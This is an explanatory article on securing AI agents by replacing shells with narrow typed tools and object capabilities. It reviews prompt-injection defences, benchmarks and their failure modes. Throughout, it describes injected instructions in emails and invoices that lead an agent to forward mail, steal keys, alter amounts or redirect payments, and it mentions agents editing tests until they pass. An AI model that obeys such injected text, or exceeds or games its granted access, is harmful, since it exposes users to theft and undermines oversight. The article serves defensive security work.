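# Narrow typed tools and object capabilities as an alternative to shells and code runners for AI agents

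## How agents act through tools, and what a capability is

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model act on other software, such as by reading files, querying a database, sending mail or running code. The model produces only text. A tool is a function that the surrounding program runs when the model outputs a request for it, so the choice of tools determines what the agent can do. Many agents, especially coding agents, get a shell (the command line of an operating system) or a Python runner. Both are generic execution tools, which run whatever command or program the model supplies.

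Designers can give an agent less than that in four ways. A narrow typed tool performs one kind of operation and accepts only arguments that fit a declared schema, a machine-checked description of the tool's name, its arguments and their types. An object capability is stricter. It is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Other designers keep the shell but put it in a sandbox, an enclosure that limits from outside which files, network addresses and processes a program can reach. Others let the model write code that can use only the capabilities someone has granted it. All four approaches address a problem older than language models, which is that programs usually run with far more power than their job requires.

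### One turn of an agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol through which programs called servers offer tools to AI applications. A weather lookup from its guide, *Architecture overview*, is enough to show how agents act through tools.

The application sends the model the user's question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema. The model responds with a tool call containing the name `weather_current` and two arguments, San Francisco for the location and imperial for the units. This call is only structured text, so it does nothing by itself. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, looks up the name, asks the user for approval if its settings require that, and passes the call to the tool's own code. That code checks the arguments, does the work and returns a line of text, "68°F, partly cloudy". The runtime adds this line to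 the model's next input. The model then either answers the user or makes another call, and a long job repeats this loop many times.

A model can emit any text, so a reliable check has to be in the runtime or the tool. The tool's result enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions.

Here is the weather tool's schema, trimmed to its working parts:

```json
{
  "name": "weather_current",
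  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string" },
      "units": { "type": "string",
                 "enum": ["metric", "imperial", "kelvin"] }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

And here is what a shell tool looks like in the same format:

```json
{
  "name": "run_shell",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "command": { "type": "string" }
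    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

If the model calls the first tool with units of "furlongs", validation fails before any weather code runs. At worst, a valid call looks up the wrong city. The second schema accepts any string, so a command passes the check whether it runs the tests, deletes the home folder, or downloads a program and starts it.

A free-string argument doesn't by itself make a tool broad. The weather tool's `location` is a free string, but the server treats it as a search term, while a shell runs its string as a program. Tools like `execute_sql`, an example in the *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), fall in between. It has a purpose and two declared arguments, a region and a query, but the query can be anything in the database's command language. Whether a tool is narrow therefore depends on what the code behind it does with its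 arguments, which the schema alone doesn't always show.

MCP standardises how tools look and how applications call them. The AI application, called the host, opens one client for each server it connects to, and a server may run on the user's own machine (the common filesystem server does) or somewhere on the internet. The client asks for the list of tools with one message and calls a tool with another. Servers must validate all inputs and put proper access controls in place. A human able to refuse a call is something the specification only says there "should" be, a weaker word in such documents than "must". When an argument is out of range, the error goes back to the model as a tool result so that it can correct itself and try again. Since the revision of July 2026 the protocol has had no sessions, as the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains: a server that needs to remember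 something between calls, a shopping basket for instance, gives out a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. None of this makes a tool narrow. A server can offer a shell through MCP as easily as a weather lookup. (MCP documents also speak of "capabilities", by which they mean the features a client or server supports. That usage has nothing to do with the security term.)

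### Permission, authority and least privilege

A list of an agent's tools is a poor guide to what the agent can bring about. In *Robust Composition*, a dissertation on how to combine programs that may not trust one another, Miller (2006) distinguishes permission from authority. A component's permission is what it may do directly, and its authority is everything it can bring about, directly or through other components it can call.

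Miller's example uses `/etc/passwd`, the file where Unix systems list user accounts. Alice has permission to write to it. Bob doesn't, but he can send messages to Alice, who writes whatever he asks into the file. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file without having permission.

A language model is always in Bob's position. It has no permission on any file or mailbox, but it may call some tools. Its authority is whatever those tools, and the programs behind them, will do when called.

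Nobody can work out exactly how much that is in general, because the answer depends on how every program along the way will behave. Miller describes two estimates that err on the safe side. The cruder one assumes the worst of every component and traces everything that anyone could reach through the existing connections. The finer one gives a smaller set by taking into account the known behaviour of some trusted components, such as a forwarder that passes on only certain messages. Listing who holds which permission today is easiest but unsafe, because it misses Bob. The finer estimate is at least possible for a narrow tool, because somebody can read its code and see what it does. A shell runs whatever command it is given next, so a reviewer has to use the crude estimate and count everything the shell can reach.

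On an ordinary computer, virtually every program a user launches runs with all of the user's authority. Miller gives the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs a window, some processor time, the user's clicks and one file for the scores, but can also delete any file the user can delete, search the user's mail and sell what it finds, and install a back door. This is called ambient authority, which a program has because of the account it runs under, without anyone having granted it for the task.

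*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out the classic principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Miller finds it unclear whether "privilege" there means permission or authority, and thinks the difference is enormous. For example, an agent whose only tool is `run_shell` has just one permission, but it has the authority of the whole account.

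How little authority a program can get by with depends, oddly enough, on how one tells it what to work on. Take two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In the first command, the shell passes two file names to `cp`, which opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. In the second, the shell opens both files and passes the open files (Unix calls them file descriptors) to `cat`, which needs only the right to read one and write to the other. In practice Unix runs both programs with all of the user's authority anyway, so they differ only in how much authority they need. The capability idea builds on this difference. The caller passes an already opened resource instead of passing a name and trusting the recipient with the power to open names.

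### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" about a problem with passing names. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

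The company's billing file was also in SYSX. A user once gave its name, `(SYSX)BILL`, as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

It is hard to say who was at fault. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but never wrote to it. The compiler worked as intended, and the code that wrote the output had been correct until someone granted the licence. Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any name in SYSX, but some people have a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to add each new one to the list. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program choose between its own authority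 and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart, so it used authority from one source to do work for the other. Capabilities remove this problem. The compiler writes statistics using its own capability to the statistics file, and writes debugging output using a capability that the user supplies. A user who holds no capability to the billing file cannot supply one, so the compiler does not need to examine any file name.

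### The rules for passing references

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn set out the original capability model in a 1966 paper on operating systems. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to the object it names. Miller applies the idea to programs built from objects, where an object is a piece of code together with the references it holds. In his object-capability model, the references are the access rights, and objects can affect one another only by sending messages through them.

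What gives the model its force is a short list of the ways in which one object, Bob, can come to hold a reference to another, Carol:

- Bob holds it from the start, because whoever set up the system arranged things so.
- Bob creates Carol.
- Someone who already holds a reference to Carol creates Bob and builds the reference into him.
- Someone who holds references to both sends Bob a message that contains the one to Carol.

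Bob can get a reference to Carol only in these four ways. He cannot look her up in a global directory or guess her address. As Miller puts it, "Only connectivity begets connectivity." If two groups of objects have no link between them, they can never acquire one, and if a single object bridges them, everything that passes between them depends on that object. A reviewer can therefore reason about authority by looking at a map of references.

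The guarantee depends on what the programming language or operating system forbids. C++ lets a program forge references by turning numbers into pointers. Standard Java lets objects communicate through shared static variables even when they hold no references to each other. Both languages need restrictions to provide the guarantee. A plain capability also grants full and permanent access, so working systems add ways to attenuate it (make a weaker version, such as a read-only view of a folder) and to revoke it.

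Identifying something does not make an ordinary string a capability. Miller holds that only knowledge limits access to plain data, so anyone who can work out a number has it, even if it is someone's private key. The Model Context Protocol applies the same distinction to its handles. When a server can identify the caller, "a handle is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's rights at each use. Otherwise, anyone who has the string can use whatever it refers to, so the string must be long, random and short-lived.

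A language model outputs only text, so it cannot literally hold an unforgeable reference. Capability-based operating systems have long handled a similar problem by having the kernel keep a table of each process's capabilities, which the process refers to by number. If the table has eight entries, asking for number nine has no effect. An agent's runtime can keep the same kind of table for a model, so that the model gains no access by writing a number that has no entry.

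### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. An email might contain a sentence asking the reader's assistant to forward the last ten messages to some address. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this indirect prompt injection, where the hostile text arrives through files, web pages or tool results. In direct prompt injection, the user's own prompt is hostile.

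An AI agent closely resembles Tymshare's compiler. It acts with the user's authority and also reads text from strangers, and the model receives the user's instructions and the strangers' text in one stream. Iyer and Babu (2026) write in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* that "LLM agents are confused deputies by construction". Their example is an agent asked only to summarise an email. If tools for sending, forwarding and deleting mail are available while it reads, the only protection is that the model may refuse to misuse them. They propose withholding such tools until the task needs them and the user, or another trusted check, has authorised their use.

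Iyer and Babu describe a confused deputy as a component tricked into misusing a right it should not have held, which is narrower than Hardy's account. Hardy's compiler did hold a needlessly broad licence, but it had a good reason to write to SYSX. The fault he identified was that it had no way to specify on whose behalf it was writing. Taking away an agent's unneeded tools removes the rights it should not have, but it does not stop a stranger's text from influencing how the agent uses a tool the task needs. Iyer and Babu accept that their own method does not prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation, or bad arguments to an authorised tool.

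Capabilities as Hardy used them run into the same limit, for a reason that did not arise in his example. The user who attacked the compiler could choose only a file name, because the compiler's code fixed everything else. An injected instruction can influence which operations the agent performs, on what, and in what order. Capabilities stop the attacker from naming something the agent was never given, but they do not stop the agent from using what it was given for the wrong purpose.

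### Two tasks

Two small tasks illustrate the comparison. In the invoice task, an agent reads the invoices in one folder, totals them and emails the total to the accounts team. In the failing-test task, an agent fixes a bug in a code repository and runs the tests.

| | What the task needs | What a shell under the user's account allows |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice task | List and read the files in one folder; add numbers; send one message to one known address | Read every file the user can read, including saved passwords and private keys; change or delete the invoices and anything else the user owns; send any of it to any address on the internet; install programs and leave them running |
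| Failing-test task | Read the repository; change its source files; start the test suite and read its output | All of the above; publish changes to the shared repository with the user's stored login; use any cloud or database credentials on the machine; edit the tests until they pass |

The invoice task needs only three typed tools: one that reads from a fixed folder, one that adds, and one that sends to a fixed address. But suppliers write the invoices, and a supplier can put an instruction to the agent in one. If the agent has a shell, following that instruction might let the supplier steal keys. With only the three tools, the agent can't reach the keys, but it still has to read the invoice and send a message. The instruction might therefore still cause a wrong total, or an email asking the accounts team to pay a different bank account.

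In the failing-test task, some of the excess comes from the folder itself. Odersky and colleagues point out that coding agents often get access to an entire project directory, which can include API keys (the passwords that programs use with online services) and other credentials, so even a tool that reads only the repository may read secrets. Running the tests is a harder problem because it executes the repository's code, which the agent has just been editing. Even a `run_tests` tool with no arguments, the narrowest possible schema, would run whatever code the agent had just written, with all the rights of the account that runs the tests.

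## The case for replacing the shell with narrow typed tools

The best-known advice against giving a model a shell is in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of ten security risks for applications built on language models from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The entry tells developers to avoid open-ended "extensions" (its word for tools) where they can, such as those that run shell commands or fetch URLs. If an application needs to write output to a file, a developer could give the model a shell, but the model could then run any other shell command too. A tool that only writes files does the same job, and the model can do far less damage with it.

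An agent that can fetch any URL can send data out, even though fetching looks safer because it only reads. The tool accepts any string as the address, so the agent can put data in it, and whoever runs the server at that address sees it.

OWASP traces the danger to three causes. Excessive functionality means that a tool can do more than the job needs, as when a document reader can also delete documents. Excessive permissions means that a tool has more rights on another system than it needs, as when a tool for reading a database logs in with an account that can also change and delete records. Excessive autonomy means that the system takes high-impact actions without anyone approving them. A developer can fix one of these and still have the other two. For example, the database tool may only let the model read, but a mistake in the tool's code would expose everything the account can do.

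OWASP's main example is an assistant that summarises incoming mail using a plugin that can also send mail. A hostile message contains instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could switch to a plugin that only reads mail, connect the plugin to the mail service with read-only access, or require the user to press "send" on every draft. Either of the first two would stop the theft whatever the model did, while the third depends on the user noticing the malicious draft. OWASP classes logging and rate limits separately, as measures that reduce the damage but don't prevent it.

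Google gives app developers much the same advice in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, which recommends a tool that reads one type of user setting over one that can "execute any shell command". It also recommends validating the arguments a model produces before acting on them, and running each action with the user's own permissions instead of those of an app-wide account. Neither page reports any tests of its advice.

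### How the restriction works

Most of the protection comes from choices the developer makes before the model reads anything. The developer writes the list of tools, and a request for anything else fails because the runtime has no code for it. A call to a listed tool must still pass the schema check.

The tool server holds the credentials for the mail or accounting system, such as a password or access token. They never enter the model's context, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal them.

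Developers can also put reading and writing in separate tools and leave out the writing tools when a task only reads. The log is easier to check too, because each entry records an operation's name and arguments, so a reviewer can search for every payment above a certain amount. A shell's log records the command that started a script but little about what the script then did.

Limiting a shell to a few approved commands may not protect as well as narrow tools do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Unix command `find`, which searches for files but can also execute code on every file it matches. An agent with permission to run only `find` may therefore be able to run anything. The paper recommends replacing `find` with a tool written only to search.

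The system behind the tool still has to make its own checks. OWASP recommends that this system, never the model, decide whether each request is allowed.

### What a type can and cannot check

A schema can check an argument's type (the amount is a number), its range (between 0 and 5,000) and whether it is on a list (the payee is one of forty approved suppliers). These checks take almost no compute and give the same result for a given argument even if an attacker has misled the model. They protect most when they rule out free text, because a number or a yes/no value, even a false one, can't carry an instruction to whoever reads it next.

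A type can't establish whether a payment is the one the user intended. A call to pay £4,200 to an approved supplier passes all three checks whether the user asked for it, the company already paid the bill yesterday, or a hostile invoice misled the model, because the arguments are identical in each case. A tool's code could look up the matching purchase order, which would catch some of these errors, but somebody has to write that check, and it depends on the company's records. Types check almost nothing about free text. A type can limit an email body to 2,000 characters, but it can't check whether the email is true.

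### The invoice task with typed tools

Here is a stricter version of the tools suggested earlier for the invoice task:

```
list_invoices()            returns the ids of the invoices in one folder
read_invoice(id)           returns the text of one invoice
record_amount(id, amount)  stores one amount, from 0.01 to 50,000.00
send_total()               adds the stored amounts, emails the sum
```

The server accepts an `id` only if `list_invoices` returned it, so it rejects a path to the user's private keys. The model supplies one number per invoice. `send_total` adds these numbers, and its code fixes the recipient and the wording of the message.

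Now suppose that a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice and the model obeys it whenever it can.

| Injected instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Email the user's private keys to an outside address | Fails: no tool reads outside the folder or accepts an address |
| Delete the other invoices | Fails: no tool deletes |
| Download a program and start it | Fails: no tool does either |
| Tell the accounts team to use a new bank account | Fails: `send_total` accepts no text |
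| Record 9,400 for this invoice instead of 940 | Works: the amount is within range |
| Record 1.00 for a competitor's invoice | Works: the `id` is valid and the amount is within range |
| Send the total before reading the last invoice | Works: the call is valid |
| Tell the user that the supplier's bank details have changed | Works: the agent's final answer is free text |

The inflated amount is perhaps the least worrying of these, because a dishonest supplier could print 9,400 on the invoice. Changing a competitor's amount is worse, since a supplier couldn't do that without the injection.

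Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a very similar task and suggest giving each file to a separate model call that has no tools and can return only a yes or no on whether the file is an invoice. A hostile file can then affect only its own classification. The same idea works here if each call reads one invoice and returns one number, which ordinary code records for that invoice, so that no invoice can change the competitor's amount. If ordinary code also decides when to send the total and what to tell the user, a hostile invoice can falsify only its own amount.

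### Choosing the tools for each task

Four tools are enough when the developer knows the task in advance. A general assistant needs tools for sending, deleting and paying, because some user will eventually ask for each. Someone or something then has to narrow the list of tools for each task.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the action-selector pattern, in which the developer chooses a fixed set of actions beforehand. The model turns the user's request into one of these actions and never sees the results. A customer-service bot, for example, might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. The developer can also write an action as a template, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in.

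They also apply the pattern to an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer. With a full shell, the assistant could in principle do every task they consider, but any file it read might contain instructions that led it to execute arbitrary code. With hardcoded commands, it is "trivially immune" to injections in the files because the model never reads them. However, whoever designs the commands then has to do most of the work, and the assistant loses most of the fuzzy searching that made a model useful. The immunity follows from the design, and they ran no experiment to measure it. The invoice agent could use this pattern only if ordinary code could extract the amounts, because the model could not read the invoices.

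The model can also choose its own tools, provided it does so before reading any outside data. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment that combines 97 tasks in office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking with attackers' goals to make 629 security test cases. One of the defences tested, the tool filter, has the model pick the tools the user's request requires at the start, and removes the others. With the filter, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases. The filter worked well largely because many of the user tasks required only reading data, while the attacks required writing or sending something.

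In 17% of the test cases, though, the attack needed only tools that the task also required, so removing other tools could not have prevented it. The filter also fails when the agent can't know which tools it needs until it sees the result of an earlier call. Debenedetti and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that in a long conversation an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later task makes the necessary tool available.

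### Rules on arguments

A filter that removes whole tools can't distinguish a payment to the landlord from a payment to a thief. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts rules on the tools' arguments as well. A rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. The rules are written in JSON Schema, which tools commonly use to declare their arguments, and ordinary code enforces them.

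A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before it has seen any untrusted text. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones blocked. Changes that permit no such call take effect automatically, and the rest need approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

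In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The task is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The agent needs more tools for that, and adding them to the rules requires approval. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the rules allow it to post only to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows `send_email`. If the hostile text leads the model to propose such a rule, the solver flags it as an expansion and the approver can refuse.

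With GPT-4o running the agent and writing the rules, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of attack tests, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, though how far that holds for narrow tools in general is disputed. The initial rules accounted for most of this reduction on AgentDojo, where attack success was 2.5% without any later changes. It was zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, and only 6% of the changes were expansions. Progent did better than the tool filter on both security and completed tasks, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the filter having to allow or block each tool entirely.

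AgentDojo's 74 tools are all typed functions for jobs such as reading mail, booking hotels and paying bills. Even without a shell, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 39.9% of cases before its tools were narrowed. The drop to 1.0% shows the benefit of narrowing a set of typed tools to fit the task. The experiment didn't include an agent with a shell, so it can't show how much replacing the shell helps.

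The 1.0% and 3.9% also come from runs in which the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver blocks nothing in that setting, so the low figures depend on GPT-4o writing sensible rules even after reading hostile text, and they don't test the formal guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that hostile tool results may lead to updates that loosen the rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Shi and colleagues also left out two of AgentDojo's attacks, which steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. They consider such attacks outside Progent's scope because the agent would be using a tool it needs in a way the rules allow.

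Progent has since held up against adaptive attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite each injection, given only the success rates of previous versions. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but the rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent. PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot injected text, blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones through.

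Across the defences, Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document requested, without naming an action. The task with Alice's email is of this kind. Such tasks also require Progent to expand its rules after reading outside text, so the approver's judgement matters most there.

### Hiding tools until a trusted step unlocks them

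Iyer and Babu's method, risk-aware causal gating, chooses the model's tools again at every step. For each tool, the developer writes a contract listing the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its level of risk. For a risky tool, the contract also names a fact that must be established before the model can see the tool. `transfer_funds`, for example, stays hidden until a separate step has confirmed the payment. At each turn, an algorithm searches for the best route from the current facts to the goal, with a penalty for risky tools, and shows the model only the tools for the next step. If no trusted step can supply the missing confirmation, the system stops and asks for outside help.

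They tested this on their own benchmark with 100 simulated tools. A scripted agent obeyed every injected instruction for which it could see a tool. Every attack succeeded when all the tools were visible, and none did with gating. They then ran seven commercially hosted models through 240 attacks each. A version of the method that ignored risk led to a dangerous call in 25% of the trials for every model, and the full method reduced this to zero. All seven models still completed the tasks that required a risky tool.

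Seven very different models got identical results because of how the benchmark works. A quarter of its attack tasks had a dangerous shortcut, which the version without the risk check always exposed. With the check, the runtime withheld the tool, and no model can call a withheld tool. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it is weak evidence of how the mechanism would handle attacks that someone else might devise. Iyer and Babu say the most important gap is the lack of a test on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo. When they let injected text forge the confirmations, the rate of dangerous calls went back up to 25%.

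Even a genuine confirmation can unlock a tool just as the model reads hostile text. In the email tasks, the agent unlocks `send_email` by reading the message it will reply to. The system takes the confirmation from verified details of the message and ignores its wording, so the text can't forge it. But the gate doesn't check what the model writes after reading the message.

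## The case for handing the agent object capabilities

A narrow tool such as `read_file(path)` still takes a name. The model supplies a string, and the tool opens the file at that path using rights that come from somewhere else, usually the account the tool server runs under. Hardy's compiler treated file names the same way. In a capability design, trusted code opens the files before the agent reads anything, and the model can only choose among them:

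```json
{
  "name": "read",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "handle": { "enum": ["inv-1", "inv-2", "inv-3"] }
    },
    "required": ["handle"]
  }
}
```

The schema lists three handles because the agent holds three capabilities, one for each invoice. *Security Like It's 1977*, a blog post by the security company Semgrep, puts the principle this way: "You can't name something you can't touch." The model can still write the path of the user's private key in the `handle` field, but that call would be invalid and wouldn't open the key.

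The stricter invoice tools described earlier work partly like object capabilities, since their server accepts only ids that `list_invoices` has returned. The user or trusted code still has to match "the June invoices" to a particular folder, but does so only once, before any supplier's text arrives.

### Handles and allowlists

The usual alternative is to let the agent pass a path and check it against a list of allowed paths. For one agent doing one task, a correct allowlist and a table of handles permit the same reads. They differ when the check contains a mistake, when one tool uses files for several purposes, and when someone has to transfer or revoke access.

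A tool with an allowlist can still open every file its account can open, so only the allowlist check limits the agent to the permitted files. The check has to recognise `..` (the parent folder), links that point to other files, and any other way to write a path. If it misses one, the agent can reach whatever the account can. With a table of handles, if a file is missing from the table, the agent can't open it.

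An allowlist also specifies which files a tool may touch but not for what purpose, so a list of permitted directories would not have stopped the attack on Hardy's compiler. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues on how people and programs share access, warns that a poorly designed capability brings the same problem back. If Alice gets one permission to query many resources, she still has to specify which one she means. She should first make a capability for that single resource, then send it with her request.

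Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that common agent frameworks by default treat showing a tool to the model as authorising its use. Iyer and Babu hide tools until a task needs them, so the model sees fewer tools, but a visible `read_file` still accepts any path its server will open.

### What the model actually holds

Because a language model handles only text, one option is to give it a bearer token, a long random string that works for whoever presents it. Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents can keep these tokens secret from someone who asks cleverly enough.

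Their draft includes a proposal by its editor, Alan Karp, who has worked on capability security for decades. In his proposal, an ordinary program with no AI, the Agent Policy Enforcer, keeps all the secrets and uses them when the agent asks. In the extreme version, the agent can reach other agents and services only through the enforcer, which can block dangerous requests. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system with a similar design. A gateway keeps the private keys and session cookies, and each capability works only for one agent, one declared task, one chain of requests and a set budget.

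If the runtime instead keeps the numbered table described earlier, the model's strings don't need to be secret, because an outsider who learns a number gains nothing. An injected instruction can still cause the model to pick the wrong entry, so the table protects best when it is short and the runtime removes entries as soon as the agent finishes with them.

### Attenuation, delegation and revocation

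The pseudocode below gives the invoice agent a read-only view of one folder, lends a single invoice to a helper agent, and then revokes both. The runtime executes all of it, and each model receives only the number 1.

```
function read_only(folder):
    return an object with folder.list and folder.read
    // it has no write or delete

function revocable(target):
    live = true
    forwarder = on any call:
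        if live: pass the call to target, return the answer
        else:    fail with "revoked"
    revoke = on call: live = false
    return forwarder, revoke

folder = open_folder("/accounts/invoices/june")
june, end_june = revocable(read_only(folder))
agent.handles[1] = june

one, end_one = revocable(only_file(june, "inv-17"))
helper.handles[1] = one

end_one()     // the helper loses inv-17, the agent keeps the folder
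end_june()    // the agent loses the folder
```

Both `read_only` and `only_file` attenuate the capability they receive. The helper can't reach the rest of the folder because its object has no operation for doing so. The helper's access also runs through the agent's forwarder, so calling `end_june` first would have cut off both the agent and the helper.

The forwarder controls only what passes through it. If `read` returned an open file instead of text, the agent could keep using that file after revocation, so a careful version wraps everything it returns in a forwarder too. Revocation also can't remove an invoice the model has already read from its context.

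An owner can also revoke access by deleting a line from an access list, but such lists handle delegation badly. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, Alice's list lets Bob read a file, and Bob wants Carol to read it too. He has to ask Alice. If she is away, he waits or, more likely, gives Carol his password. If Alice adds Carol, the log records Alice's change but not Bob's request, so Alice may not know whom to hold responsible if Carol misuses the file. Bucci and colleagues call password sharing "impersonation" and reserve "delegation" for access that the giver can revoke separately and whose use the log can attribute to the recipient.

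### Passing capabilities between agents

Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that systems become less secure when designers forbid people from passing on their access, as designers often want to do. Suppose someone who may query and update a database wants a half-trusted program to run one query. They could give the program a capability that only permits queries. If the rules forbid that, they will be tempted to lend the program their own credential, which also permits updates and makes the program's actions look like theirs. If they can't lend the credential, they can still relay the program's requests. Karp would rather state a preference against delegation, ask for a reason when someone overrides it, and log the exceptions.

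His argument is about people who have work to finish, and part of it no longer applies when a runtime holds an agent's references, because the agent then has no credential to lend. The agent can still read a file and relay the text to another agent. Kris Kowal, the technical lead of Familiar, a program for managing what bots and apps can do, addresses this kind of relaying in a Hacker News thread started by zmanian. He says designers should assume that all the agents in a network share every capability that any of them holds, which is Miller's cruder estimate of authority applied to a group. Kowal therefore advises them to build in revocation from the start and watch which agents they introduce to one another.

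Other designers start from identity. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which users delegate limited permissions to an agent and keep a clear record of who is accountable. Bucci and colleagues think an agent's identity is of little use, because the agent may exist for only seconds, may not be able to protect the secret that proves who it is, and doesn't respond to punishment. They want the system that guards a resource to check for proof that the request is authorised, whoever sent it.

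That proof can be a chain in which Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, each passing on no more authority than they hold. Without such a chain, every request has to go back to the owner. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* quotes Karp: "every private in the army is saying 'Yes sir, Mr. President.'" If Dave misuses the resource, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible. Bucci and colleagues concede that this helps much less when the last link is an agent, because nobody can punish it and blaming the person who wrote an innocent prompt seems unfair.

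In the Foresight Institute's *Mark Miller Fireside Chat on Computational Market Places*, Miller approaches AI through the links between software engineering and economics, and suggests studying how intelligence emerges in human institutions.

### PORTICO: a task contract and temporary handles

An agent's needs change as it works, so it is hard to choose the right capabilities at the start. A task may need broad access, but the agent should keep that access "ideally not one second longer" than the task requires, according to Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests PORTICO, which gives a coding agent extra access for part of a task and then removes it. PORTICO is a reference monitor, a trusted component that every action must pass through and that can refuse any action.

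In his running example, the agent has to add an optional timeout to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. Before the run, somebody writes a task contract (how much work that takes is a separate matter). In shortened form it reads:

```
allowed at the start:  src/api.py                   read, write
                       tests/test_api.py            read, write
allowed on request:    src/serialization.py         read, write
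                       tests/test_serialization.py  read
    until:             tests pass, subgoal complete or phase exit
forbidden:             notes/packaging.md           read
                       requirements.txt             write
                       every network host
```

The agent then works through a cycle of request, grant and invocation:

1. The model asks for access to the serialization file. Its request can select a rule that the contract already contains but can't create one. A request for the packaging notes matches no rule, so the monitor refuses it.
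2. The monitor issues a grant. It creates handles such as `g0001:r1` and adds them to the tools the model sees on its next turn. It hasn't read or changed any file yet.
3. The model reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass and the grant closes. The monitor takes the handles off the menu before the next turn and rejects any call that repeats them.

The monitor keeps the meaning of each handle on its own side. A handle works only for one task, one resource, one kind of access, one effect and one epoch, the period during which its grant is open. For a capability α in the current state s, the test is:

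```
J(α, s) = global_ok(α) and phase_ok(α) and (init(α) or live(α))
```

Here `global_ok` means that no task-wide prohibition applies, and `phase_ok` means that the current stage of the work permits the action. The last part requires either that the agent had the capability from the start (`init`) or that the capability's handle belongs to an open grant that covers the action (`live`). When a grant closes, `live` becomes permanently false for its handles, so accessing the same file again requires a new grant with a new handle.

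Only trusted events can close or renew a grant: the result of a test the monitor launched, a message from the program that manages the workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person. If the model writes that the subgoal is complete, the monitor logs the claim as untrusted text but doesn't act on it. An instruction hidden in a repository file therefore can't extend a grant by influencing what the model writes.

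### What PORTICO's tests found

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that gave the same access as PORTICO at the same turns but never took it back. In ten runs, both systems completed the task, stayed within the contract and made identical decisions up to the moment of closure. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the other system permitted all ten. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write through an old handle, PORTICO executed none of the writes and the other system executed all six. The results were the same in six cases where a live model, told to reuse an old handle, tried to change files, alter a git repository or contact a network host.

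The comparison system is PORTICO with closure switched off, so a correct implementation should produce a clean split. Santos-Grueiro calls the six-case tests targeted follow-ups and doesn't present them as estimates of how often an attack would work. How often a real agent would misuse leftover access is still unknown.

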